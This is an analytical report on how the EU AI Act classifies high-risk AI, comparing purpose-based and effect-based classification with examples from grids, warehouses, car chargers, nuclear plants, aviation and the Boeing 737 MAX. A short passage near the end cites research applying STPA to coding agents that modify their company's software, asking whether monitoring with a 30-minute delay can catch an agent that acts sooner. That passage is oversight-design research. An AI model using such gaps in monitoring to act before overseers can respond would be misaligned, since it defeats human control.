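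The clearest conflict with Article 6(1b) is the Commission's classification of an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead companies trading electricity, affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply, but says the system is not high-risk because of the "lack of a direct link between the system and potential harm". Article 6(1b) applies to any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, with no requirement for a direct link and no exception for infrastructure.

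The Commission has two possible defences. The entry in Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" as safety components, so it could argue that intention matters more here than for products. But a forecaster's provider does intend it for use in running the grid, which might be enough if Article 6(1b) makes the forecaster a safety component. The Commission could also argue that a system does not "endanger" people if traders, grid operators and protective relays would all have to respond badly before anyone was hurt. This argument is better and may justify leaving out that forecaster, but it does not justify leaving out every optimiser, since some control equipment directly.

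The Commission's other examples don't follow a consistent rule. A traffic control system that gives some road users priority counts as high-risk, although the Commission describes better traffic flow as a key advantage. This is partly because the Commission applies the failure test, since a malfunction could cause accidents or block ambulances. It excludes software that warns grid operators of likely outages, because a false warning does not create an outage. It doesn't consider what happens if operators rely on the software and it misses a real outage.

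The outage example also depends partly on a human making the final decision. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission explains that human involvement does not change whether a system falls under an Annex III use, so a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by requiring a person to approve its outputs. The provider may be able to claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk.

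The European Commission will have to revise the draft because it still quotes the old definition of a safety component. The Commission's *AI Act* web page describes infrastructure safety components as those whose failure could put people's life and health at risk. That description is closer to Article 6(1b) than the draft's chapter on infrastructure is.

### Employment

Warehouse and delivery software can be high-risk without being a safety component. A separate entry in Annex III covers AI that allocates work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. This entry would probably cover an AI system that ranks warehouse workers by speed, even if its provider cares only about output. Classification still depends on the system's purpose, which here is managing workers. A program that estimates delivery times from distance and traffic alone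 might not qualify, though it could put the same pressure on riders.

### Four test cases

Yokogawa's agents at the Fadhili gas plant are a useful test case for harm through failure. A similar plant in the EU would fall within gas supply, which the European Commission interprets as including gas treatment. Acid gas can contain hydrogen sulphide, which is highly poisonous. If a failure of the agents could endanger workers despite the plant's other protections, Article 6(1b) would make them a safety component. Under the Commission's draft, however, the provider could argue that the agents only optimise the process and that separate systems handle safety. The agents could then avoid high-risk status unless they also counted as part of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

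The text can be applied to a shrinking safety margin, as with the learning controller that let hot-water tanks in Dutch houses cool towards the temperatures at which Legionella grows. If a failure left the water too cool for weeks, the bacteria could grow, so the controller might meet the failure test whichever way a court reads "malfunctioning". The separate heating cycle every two weeks would weaken that argument.

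Whether the controller was high-risk would then depend on the type of heater, even though the bacteria would grow equally well in an electric or a gas tank. An electric heater with a wireless connection would probably come under the radio equipment law, which does not require an outside check of its safety. A gas water heater does need an outside check, so the same controller could be high-risk there.

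People rely on Tesla's Autopilot as a convenience feature. It should be a safety component under the European Commission's lane-assistance example, because it would endanger people if its software steered into a barrier. The main danger NHTSA found was that drivers stop watching the road, but the classification does not depend on that. Autopilot would therefore be high-risk for a somewhat different reason, and it would be up to vehicle law to make Tesla deal with inattentive drivers.

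The half a million car chargers that start at midnight are the hardest case for the Act. If each charger uses AI to find the cheapest minute and one charger's schedule fails, one car might be left without enough charge. The failure test is applied to each system in the context of its own product, so none of the chargers would be a safety component under it. The Commission treats several AI systems as one when they form part of a larger system and jointly influence a decision, but chargers from different makers that only respond to the same price don't fit that description.

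The answer could change if one company controlled all the chargers through a central AI system. A single error could then switch on 3.5 GW of charging at once, so there would be a strong argument that the system's failure endangers people. The Commission includes demand response, in which customers adjust their electricity use to help the grid, among the services that infrastructure rules can cover. But the company would still have to be designated a critical entity, and under the current draft it could argue that its software only optimises charging costs.

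## Does classification by purpose miss hazards systematically?

Half a million car chargers starting together are a hazard that the AI Act probably misses. Critics of classification by purpose can go further and argue that such misses follow a pattern. The argument has four premises:

1. The provider declares what a system is for.
2. The system's effect on safety depends on its setting, its scale and how far people rely on it, and the provider may not see any of these.
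3. The failure test doesn't clearly cover systems that cause harm while working as designed.
4. No other law covers the hazards that the AI Act leaves out.

Of the four premises, the one about other laws is false as stated, and the other three are true of only some systems. If all four were true, the Act would consistently miss systems that companies sell to improve performance but that become dangerous because of their surroundings.

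### The case for a narrow definition

The new definition of a safety component was part of a political bargain. In spring 2026 the European Parliament wanted to move all the product laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the Act's main requirements don't apply directly. National governments objected that the high-risk rules would then largely cease to apply to products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) describes the compromise package they were offered instead, which included a definition meant "to clearly reduce the number of AI systems" in the high-risk class. The final law includes a new definition and moves machinery to Section B.

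Lawmakers mainly wanted legal certainty. The European Union added in recital 7 that AI does not fulfil a safety function merely because it operates inside a regulated product. A company that adds software to predict where people will wait for a lift can therefore begin its classification with what the software does rather than with the dangers of lifts.

Industry bodies stressed cost. CECIMO's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) cites a Commission analysis in which a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system could pay up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards, a maximum of about €1.07 million after five further years. If the makers of 1,000 harmless optimisers each paid that maximum, they would spend over €1 billion in total and prevent no injuries.

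These figures are upper limits, and the statement was about overlapping laws, not the definition. The Commission originally estimated a company's maximum compliance cost at €10,000 but later accepted that several of its estimates could be too low, according to a March 2026 briefing by European Parliament Research. The Commission also estimated that its proposed amendments would save up to €429.5 million a year, over half of it from looser rules on AI training for staff. It did no separate impact assessment of these changes because it considered them "technical in nature", and the new definition entered the negotiations later. So there is no official estimate of how much the definition saves or how many dangerous systems it leaves out.

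A narrow high-risk class can also help regulators concentrate on the greatest risks. Suppose 1,000 systems are classed as high-risk, 100 of them are dangerous, and inspectors can check 100 a year at random. They will find about ten dangerous ones. If a narrower definition leaves 300 systems, 80 of them dangerous, the same inspectors will find about 27, even though the definition excludes 20 dangerous systems. But if only 25 of the 300 are dangerous, they will find about eight. Narrowing the class therefore helps inspectors find more dangerous systems only if it raises the share of systems in the class that are dangerous.

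VDMA, the association of Germany's machinery makers, wanted to go further. It proposed a limit from the Machinery Regulation that excludes components a product needs to function. A furnace can't run without temperature control, so an AI controller might have fallen outside the class even if its failure could start a fire. Lawmakers did not adopt this limit. VDMA also said it would rather keep the original rules than accept a halfway solution, which it warned might create more confusion.

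### What providers declare and what they know

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns of "risk hacking", in which providers choose a way of measuring risk that keeps their systems out of the high-risk class. It notes that the Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk. The paper is mainly concerned with fundamental rights, but a company facing a €319,000 bill has the same incentive to choose a favourable measure when the risk is a fire.

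The provider of an optimiser rarely needs to manipulate the product's stated purpose, because it can truthfully write that the product saves energy. The failure test is supposed to catch dangerous optimisers, but the provider is the first to apply it. A regulator can disagree later only if it notices the system.

More precise statements of purpose would help. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, recommends that providers describe intended purposes in testable terms. The maker of the hypothetical reactor's optimiser could write that it raises output between 80 and 85 °C, that it is only for sites with a separate automatic shutdown, and that nobody should use its forecasts as an alarm. An inspector could check what the plant does against that description, but not against a phrase such as "improves efficiency".

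How much a provider knows about the setting varies. Yokogawa connected its agents to one particular gas plant, so it could hardly claim that it couldn't have known about the plant's hazards. A company that sells a million thermostats doesn't know which homes have a frail occupant. Providers can also lose track of systems they once understood. In one of Ferrario's examples, a hospital's engineers modify an AI system that triages emergency patients. The provider doesn't directly oversee the changes, but insists that the system is still the same one.

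KAN (2026), a German commission on workplace safety and standards that includes employers, employees and government, points out that companies using AI need information from providers to assess hazards at work. The provider knows how the software can go wrong and the employer knows what it is connected to, so each could assess the risks honestly and still miss a hazard that arises only when the two are combined.

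### Systems that are dangerous only when they work

The failure test should catch much of the AI that controls dangerous equipment directly, so the premise about harm without failure matters mainly for systems that do little damage when they break, such as the car chargers and delivery apps. If a delivery app's time estimates failed completely, riders would see blanks or absurd numbers and ignore them. When the app works, it can give every rider two minutes less than they need. In both examples, the harm comes from many people or devices following the same instructions, so examining how a single system fails reveals little about the danger. It is unclear how many other systems are like this.

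### Laws that apply whatever a system is for

Several other EU laws cover optimisers without asking whether their purpose is safety.

| Law | Who has the main duty | When it acts | Main limit for optimisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery and similar product laws | Manufacturer | Before sale | Cover a product, not a whole site |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Maker of consumer goods | Mostly before sale | Does not cover industrial equipment |
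| Workplace safety law | Employer | Before and during use | Employer may not understand the software |
| Major-accident law | Operator of a hazardous site | Before and during use | Covers only sites with large amounts of dangerous substances |
| Market surveillance | National authority | After signs of danger, ideally before harm | Authority has to learn of the system |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | After harm | Injured person has to bring a claim |

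A machinery maker has to assess the hazards of the whole machine, including those from foreseeable misuse, whatever each part is for. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, also has some rules for AI. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) explains that control systems must stay within defined limits, record safety-related decisions and allow people to correct them. But these rules cover only autonomous mobile machines and machines whose behaviour evolves by itself, so they would not apply to a fixed machine whose AI finished learning in the factory.

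TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of German testing companies, examined 12 product laws and found no AI-specific requirements in 11 of them. Its owners earn money from testing, so they have an interest in keeping the rules strict, but the finding is easy to check against the laws. Laws without AI-specific requirements can still cover AI hazards. The gas appliance law, for example, requires a boiler to be safe whether a simple thermostat or a neural network controls the flame. But it does not require the checks on training data and human oversight that the AI Act imposes on high-risk systems.

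For warehouses, the most relevant law is the 1989 Framework Directive on safety at work. The European Economic and Social Committee (2025), an EU advisory body, credits it with structural improvements in conditions in member states. Employers must assess risks to their workers and adapt the work to the individual, especially to reduce the effects of monotonous tasks and a preset pace. These duties cover a picking target whether a manager or an algorithm sets it. KAN notes that EU law sets only minimum requirements in this area and that countries may adopt stricter ones, so protection can vary.

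The Seveso III Directive requires operators of chemical sites to prevent major accidents and to have procedures for managing changes to their installations. A new optimiser could be such a change. The directive would cover a fuel depot like Buncefield, which the AI Act's infrastructure category leaves out.

Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can investigate any AI system they have good reason to consider dangerous, even if it is not high-risk. They can take foreseeable use into account, so they can investigate a system that causes harm while working as designed. But Article 82, which lets them order changes to a system that complies with the Act and is still dangerous, mentions only high-risk systems. To act against an optimiser that is not classified as high-risk, an authority would have to show that the provider had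 misclassified it, or rely on the EU's general market surveillance law, which covers products liable to endanger their users.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, so no court has used it yet. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defects even if they were not negligent. To decide whether a product is defective, a court considers foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, and other products that people are likely to use with it. The court can presume a defect that is excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The risk of being sued may make companies more careful before they sell a product. It will have less effect where nobody can trace an injury to the software, as with a picker's sore shoulder or a death during a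 blackout.

These laws also apply to optimisers, which reduces the gap but does not close it. The gap is widest for collective hazards, because most of the laws cover one product, one employer or one site at a time. None would clearly require a charger's manufacturer to consider the combined effect of half a million chargers at midnight, so Britain needed a specific rule for that.

### Objections from unions and consumer groups

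Most public criticism in 2026 concerned moving product laws out of the Act's direct requirements, and little of it concerned the definition. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, put the case on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in August. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake when someone steps out from behind a stack of boxes. The AI doesn't recognise the person, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault.

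Ståhl and Romani warn that narrowing the definition any further could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk class. Braking is a poor example of a hazard that classification by purpose would miss, because the system's purpose is to prevent collisions. The example better supports their main complaint, that nobody yet knows how complete the replacement rules for machinery will be.

ETUC had criticised the definition more directly in May. Its statement, republished by Estonia's trade union confederation, EAKL, as *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), warns that AI in products used by workers could reach the market without being classified as high-risk. That is possible, but the statement describes the high-risk class as covering only systems "intended to function as safety components". It omits the failure test, which could still make some of these systems high-risk.

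industriAll Europe's *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), a letter on behalf of seven million workers, asked Parliament's negotiator for evidence that the existing rules placed a disproportionate burden on machinery makers. It also asked whether the Commission had assessed the effect on workers' safety. These were reasonable questions, though the letter itself gave no example of an injury that a narrower definition would allow.

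Consumer groups made a broader objection. In BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), four organisations warned that any change to the classification rules, "however limited, risks creating a major loophole", and criticised the lack of a proper impact assessment. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, also criticised the process. It argued in *AI omnibus* (2026) that combining an urgent delay with lasting changes would make lawmakers put speed before quality. The amendment took eight months from proposal to publication, compared with 39 for the original Act.

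### When a miss is systematic

The Act would probably miss some hazards, but for different reasons.

| System | Probable result in the EU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-treatment agents like Yokogawa's | Possibly missed | Draft guidelines exclude tools that only optimise cost or efficiency |
| Software that estimates delivery times | Possibly missed | Managing workers is not its stated purpose |
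| Learning controller in an electric water heater | Probably missed | The heater needs no outside safety check |
| Half a million separate car chargers | Probably missed | The failure test considers one system at a time |
| Optimiser for a whole chemical plant | Possibly missed | It may not be part of any regulated product |
| Tesla's Autopilot | Probably caught | Its failure would endanger people |
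| AI that ranks warehouse workers by speed | Probably caught | The employment category covers it |

Stated purpose is the main reason for only two of the five possible misses, so changing the purpose test would not fix the other three. The condition that a product must need an outside check may be just as important, particularly for machinery. According to industriAll Europe, negotiators on the 2023 Machinery Regulation cut the number of machinery categories that need such a check from 25 to six.

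Seven cases can't show how often the Act misses dangerous systems. For the misses to be systematic in the critics' sense, a performance purpose has to make a miss more likely. The relevant quantity is the difference between two rates:

$$D=P(\text{missed}\mid\text{dangerous, sold for performance})-P(\text{missed}\mid\text{dangerous, sold for safety})$$

If both rates are 20%, $D$ is zero, and the Act misses many hazards, but purpose is not the cause. If the rates are 20% and 5%, purpose matters a great deal.

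To measure $D$, researchers would need a sample of AI systems chosen without regard to their classification. Engineers would judge how dangerous each system was without knowing how its provider had described it, and the researchers would then look up the classifications. If the true miss rates were 20% and 5%, about 75 dangerous systems of each kind would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. The researchers would also need to record how severe the possible harm was and whether another law already dealt with it. A 20% miss rate would matter much less if workplace inspectors caught nearly all of the missed systems.

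The wording of the Act shows that a dangerous optimiser can fall outside the high-risk class, but not how often this happens. A study to measure the frequency would be premature now. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the new paragraphs of Article 6 apply only from 2 August 2028.

### The gap in incident reports

The Act's incident reports won't provide the missing data. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, usually within 15 days. The duty covers an "incident or malfunctioning", so it can include harm from a system that worked as designed. But a provider that has decided its optimiser isn't high-risk doesn't have to report such incidents, even if the decision was wrong.

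Suppose optimisers classified as high-risk cause ten serious incidents a year, and optimisers that providers have wrongly left out of that class cause 30. Authorities would receive reports of only the first ten, so the exception for performance systems would appear to be working well. If a regulator then corrected every classification, reports would rise from ten to 40, and AI might seem to have become more dangerous even though the number of incidents had not changed.

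Even when a system is classified correctly, accidents will not always have to be reported. Under Article 2(2) of the amended Act, the reporting duty does not apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, which include vehicles and now machinery. The Commission's replacement rules for machinery will go into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which concerns how manufacturers design and build machines, so a duty to report accidents doesn't obviously belong there. The forklift that Ståhl and Romani describe could injure someone without anyone having to report the accident under the AI Act.

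Some of these accidents will appear in other records. Employers must list accidents that keep someone off work for more than three working days, and makers of consumer products must report accidents that kill or seriously harm people. But someone filling in a form about a strained shoulder or a scald may not mention the software that set the pace or the temperature. Accident forms could include a question about whether an automated system was controlling the speed, temperature or schedule at the time, which would be useful whatever the provider had called its product.

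A register of classification decisions would also help. The European Economic and Social Committee wanted providers to register or notify authorities, where necessary, when they conclude that a system isn't high-risk. The Act's original register would have been too narrow, because it covered only systems under a listed use whose providers claimed an exemption. An optimiser whose provider never considered it a safety component would not have appeared in it.

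Even complete accident records would leave out the upsets that protection layers stop, so plants would also need to share their records of demands.

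## Classification by the consequences of failure and of normal operation

Engineers in aviation, carmaking and nuclear power classify equipment before it has caused an accident, by working out what would happen if it failed. This effect-based classification sorts systems by the harm they can cause or contribute to, whatever their stated purpose. The EU's failure test is a simple version with a yes-or-no answer. Those industries grade how severe the harm would be, and one American nuclear plant has also counted how often a component's safety label didn't match its real effect on safety.

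### How aviation grades a failure

Airliner designers list the aircraft's functions and consider what the failure of each would do to the aircraft and the people on board. US and European regulators sort these effects into five grades of severity. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be and the more thoroughly the developer must check any software involved.

| Grade | Typical effect | Highest average frequency | Software level |
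|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | Once in a billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous | A few people badly hurt or killed, crew overloaded | Once in 10 million | B |
| Major | Some injuries or much more work for the crew | Once in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight inconvenience | Once in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

A catastrophic failure must also never result from a single fault, however unlikely that fault is.

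An analysis by effect has to cover everything a system can do to its surroundings, including through its heat and wiring. Judged only by the loss of its function, a passenger entertainment system would belong in the bottom row, since nobody is hurt when the films stop, but it also draws power through cables above the ceiling. In 1998 a fire brought down Swissair Flight 111 off Nova Scotia and killed all 229 people on board. Canadian investigators found that a cable from the entertainment system had arced near where the fire most likely began, though they could not establish that it was the first to arc.

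### How carmakers grade a malfunction

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, combines three scores. Severity runs from 1 for light injuries to 3 for probable deaths. Exposure, from 1 to 4, describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from 1, where at least 99% of drivers could prevent the harm, to 3, where fewer than 90% could. The standard gives the results in a table, but adding the scores produces the same levels. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, and 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

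Suppose lane-centring software wrongly steers towards oncoming traffic on a two-lane road. A head-on crash can kill, so severity is 3. Most people spend more than a tenth of their driving time on such roads, so exposure is 4. If the steering force is weak enough for 99% of drivers to overcome it in time, controllability is 1 and the total of 8 gives level B. If only 95% react in time because some drivers have relaxed, the level rises to C, and if fewer than 90% do, it rises to D.

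The software fault is the same in all three cases, but the grade changes with how much drivers rely on the feature. Selling lane centring as a comfort feature doesn't affect the grade. Engineers have to estimate drivers' reliance before the car goes on sale. Under ISO 26262, they can assume a licensed driver who is fit to drive and obeys the law, but they must also consider foreseeable misuse. They can't get the missing percentage from NHTSA's Autopilot figures, which cover only the incidents the agency investigated.

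### Four boxes for nuclear components

US nuclear regulation traditionally treated a component as "safety-related" if the plant relied on it in a fixed set of accidents, called design-basis events, that designers had to plan for. Safety-related components had to meet special requirements for testing, paperwork and resistance to earthquakes. In *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave plants a voluntary alternative, 10 CFR 50.69, which also classifies components by their effect on safety.

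*Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, a rule published in the eCFR, defines a function as "safety significant" if its loss or degradation could seriously affect risk, the safety margin or the plant's overlapping defences. The rule sorts components into four risk-informed safety classes (RISC) by whether they are classified as safety-related and whether their functions are safety significant. A RISC-2 component is not classified as safety-related but performs a safety-significant function, much like an optimiser with an emergent safety role.

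The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, tried the idea first under an exemption the NRC granted in 2001. The plant's *Status Review of the Exemption from Certain Special Treatment Requirements* (2004) gives the results for 66,058 components.

| | Safety-significant | Low safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1: 3,971 | RISC-3: 13,755 |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2: 456 | RISC-4: 47,876 |

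About 78% of the components with a safety label had little effect on safety. Only 0.9% of the unlabelled components were significant, but they made up 10% of all significant components. Someone who checked only labelled equipment would have missed these and spent most of the effort on components that mattered little.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The plant's two reactors are nearly identical and many of its systems have three parallel copies, so one judgement could add six components to a box. The team also began with 29 safety systems, where it had found 372 RISC-2 components by July 2001, so the share might differ in the rest of the plant. Most components were conventional equipment, such as valves and breakers, and the original labels came from engineers studying accidents. A label based on a vendor's sales material could be better or worse.

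Figures from other plants cover only safety-related components found to be low-risk. *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, testimony from the US Congress's audit office, describes a plant where 515 of 635 regulated valves and 12 of 33 pumps presented a low safety risk. Gasque (2025), in *10 CFR 50.69 RMS Implementation Case Study*, describes a utility that recently moved safety-related radiation monitors into RISC-3. The South Texas count of 456 is unusually useful because neither source counts unlabelled components that proved significant.

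### Measuring significance

South Texas ranked components partly with a risk model, which estimates how often the reactor core would be damaged. Two measures come from the model:

$$\mathrm{RAW}=\frac{F_{\text{failed}}}{F},\qquad \mathrm{FV}=\frac{F-F_{\text{perfect}}}{F}$$

Here $F$ is the estimated frequency of core damage, $F_{\text{failed}}$ is the frequency if the component has failed, and $F_{\text{perfect}}$ is the frequency if it never fails. Risk achievement worth (RAW) measures how much higher the risk would be without the component. Fussell–Vesely importance (FV) measures how much of the current risk involves its failure. A component ranked low only if its RAW was below 2 and its FV was below 0.005. A RAW above 100 put it in the highest class whatever its FV. The plant later added a buffer zone just under the lower limits, from 1.8 to 2.0 for RAW and 0.004 to 0.005 for FV, so that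 staff could watch borderline components.

The same measures work for an optimiser. The hypothetical chemical reactor had 0.0005 runaway reactions a year without an optimiser and 0.005 with one that caused ten times as many demands. Suppose an improved version causes the extra demands only when it malfunctions, which is 1% of the time. The accident rate is then 0.000545 a year, the RAW is 9.2 and the FV is 0.083, so the optimiser is significant on both measures. If it malfunctions only 0.01% of the time, the FV drops to 0.0009, well under the limit. The RAW is still about 10, so people can use it to identify equipment they might otherwise ignore because it rarely fails.

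However, both measures are relative, so an optimiser's rank can fall just because the rest of the plant has become more dangerous. If the same plant had another, unrelated fault that caused 0.01 accidents a year, the first optimiser's RAW would fall to 1.4 and its FV to 0.0043. It would then rank low, although it was as dangerous as before. George Apostolakis, who chaired the committee reviewing the South Texas request, made this point with a similar example at a hearing recorded in NRC's *Joint Subcommittees on Plant Operations and Reliability & Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2001).

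South Texas also ran an absolute check by multiplying the failure rates of all the low-ranked components in the model by ten. The estimated frequency of core damage rose by only about 2%. Apostolakis asked why the plant needed the importance measures if it could run this check. An NRC official replied that the model left out most of the plant's equipment, including some that could have a strong effect on risk.

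The model in fact settled few of the classifications. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *South Texas Project Nuclear Operating Company Requests for Exemption* (2001), the importance measures covered about 6% of the components, and an expert panel judged the other 94%. The panel considered five questions about each function:

- Would its failure directly start an accident?
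- Would its loss disable another significant system?
- Does it help to control an accident?
- Do the emergency procedures call for it?
- Does it matter when the reactor is shut down or changing mode?

An optimiser could score highly on the first two questions without having any safety function. The panel rated each answer from zero to five and gave the questions different weights. Apostolakis objected that the third and fourth questions could count the same thing twice, since emergency procedures mostly list equipment that controls accidents. He also thought "subjective" described this part of the method more accurately than the plant's term, "deterministic". The panel could raise a component's rank above the model's result but not lower it, which limited any temptation to downgrade equipment.

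South Texas Project staff found some equipment hard to classify. Breakers were difficult because a faulty one could affect equipment further up the circuit. The staff withdrew their results for instrument cabinets because the cabinets contained parts without tag numbers, which therefore appeared on no list. An optimiser that a vendor installs on an existing control computer could be overlooked in the same way.

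The owner of a RISC-2 component must monitor it and ensure it performs as well as the analysis assumed. Under the rule in eCFR, the owner must also report any event that prevented, or would have prevented, the component from performing its significant function. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent for an optimiser outside the high-risk class. Nuclear plants must review their classifications at least once every two refuelling outages, typically every three or four years. That interval is reasonable for valves but long for software that a vendor retrains every few months.

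### What the analysis costs

NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for §50.69* quotes an estimate from a group of plant owners that classifying 12 systems at a site with one reactor would cost $2.4 million over three years, or about $200,000 a system, including changes to procedures and maintenance. NRC expected three people to spend two weeks preparing each system and eight people to spend three days discussing it, or 54 person-days per system. South Texas took 18 to 20 months to classify its first 29 systems.

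The owners expected to save $1.1 million a year per reactor, mainly because RISC-3 parts no longer need special treatment. South Texas had a quote of $34,000 for two safety-related flow guides and could buy identical commercial ones for $842. These savings make a voluntary rule attractive, but they come from finding components that matter less than their label suggests, while finding a RISC-2 component usually brings extra work. A regulator looking for dangerous optimisers could not rely on the same incentive, because an optimiser outside the high-risk class has no special requirements to remove.

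A thermostat maker could spread the cost of one analysis over a million homes, but a vendor of plant-wide optimisers might need a new one for every site. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards doubted that even other nuclear plants could simply copy what South Texas had done. Preset criteria would be cheaper, but they can miss local dangers. NRC staff noted that 14 such criteria the industry proposed for pipes and similar equipment would rate some areas as low in significance even though a flood there had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core.

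### Harm without a failure

Risk achievement worth (RAW) and Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) both describe what happens when a component fails, so they don't measure the risk from an optimiser that runs a reactor close to its limit in normal operation. In the car industry, ISO 21448 covers such cases, where a working system is hazardous because its capabilities are limited or its specification is incomplete. For example, the designers of Uber's test car in Tempe had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse.

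ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers redesign the car to deal with the known hazardous scenarios, and search for the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. With road tests alone, a company would need to drive about 30 million kilometres without meeting an unknown hazard to be 95% confident that the hazard arises less than once in 10 million kilometres. It might have to repeat that driving after a major software update.

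Nancy Leveson developed STPA to find accidents that can happen without a broken part, and analysts can use it before a hazard appears. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Next, they ask four questions about every control action, and finally they work out how each unsafe action could come about.

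The table applies the four questions to two kinds of optimiser. The first controls a hot-water tank and can order the disinfection cycle that heats it to 65 °C. The second tells a warehouse worker which item to pick next.

| When is the action unsafe? | Heating the tank to 65 °C | Assigning the next item |
|---|---|---|
| If it doesn't happen | The tank has been lukewarm for weeks and bacteria are growing | The waiting time counts against the worker, who then has to rush |
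| If it happens | Someone is showering and no valve mixes in cold water | The item is heavy, the shelf is low and the worker has a sore back |
| If it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Bacteria have already spread into the pipes | The worker's arms haven't recovered from the last lift |
| If it stops too soon or lasts too long | The bottom of the tank is still cool | The same person picks for a whole ten-hour shift |

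The software could do everything in the table while meeting its specification. Each answer can also become a constraint, such as a rule that the whole tank must reach 65 °C at least every two weeks. The first question in the table could lead a team that knew little about Legionella to keep the disinfection cycle outside the software's control, as the engineers in the Dutch hot-water trial did.

STPA has two weaknesses as a basis for classification. It lists unsafe situations but gives no probabilities, so a regulator would still need a severity scale and a cut-off. The results also depend on the analysts. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, acknowledge that different people working from the same documents would plausibly identify different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make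 judgements open to checking. But it would be a problem in law, where two companies with the same product should be placed in the same class.

Researchers have begun to use STPA on AI, though mostly for software that handles information. Carlucci and colleagues combined it with two related methods to study a typical AI company that lets coding agents change its own software. They used only public documents, in which they found someone with the power to widen the agents' use but nobody with the matching power to narrow it. They also asked whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough for an agent that can act much sooner. Barrett and colleagues compiled a list of AI-specific causes for analysts to consider and tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency that monitors chats. Their work covers a simple system with one controller, and they have not yet fully dealt with systems with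 no single controller, such as half a million car chargers from different makers.

### Effect-based categories in AI rules

In April 2025, the US government adopted a category for its own use of AI based on the AI's effects. Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defined AI as "high-impact" if its output was a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a human oversaw them. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards such as testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring, and had to stop using systems without the required safeguards unless a senior official granted a waiver.

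Suppose a government hospital lets AI set the temperature of its hot water to save energy. The AI's output directly determines the temperature, which affects patients' health, so the system should count as high-impact despite its purpose. But the hospital would recognise this only if someone there knew about Legionella. The memorandum also listed uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure and the movement of robots and vehicles. An official who checked only the list could overlook the hot water. The memorandum did not cover private companies unless they supplied AI to an agency.

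South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to private companies. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights and that are used in a listed area, such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear power or transport. An optimiser for a power grid could therefore qualify whatever its provider's aim, while one that controls an equally dangerous chemical reactor might not. The list makes the law more predictable but leaves out hazards in other industries. Companies must assess for themselves whether their AI is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm.

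### The Boeing 737 MAX

The most serious recent failure of effect-based classification involved conventional software. Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s in certain manoeuvres, which also helped airlines avoid expensive simulator training. When a sensor indicated the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

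Boeing had graded the effect of MCAS acting by mistake in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it with a procedure they already knew. That grade allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor, which the rules would have forbidden for a catastrophic failure.

The assumption required pilots to be very reliable. If MCAS failed as often as its grade permitted, pilots could fail to recover the aircraft at most once in 10,000 cases before crashes exceeded the limit for catastrophic failures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive typically assumes that a plant operator fails at least once in 100 demands. Pilots train more intensively for emergencies, but few people in any job are known to fail as rarely as once in 10,000 cases when surprised.

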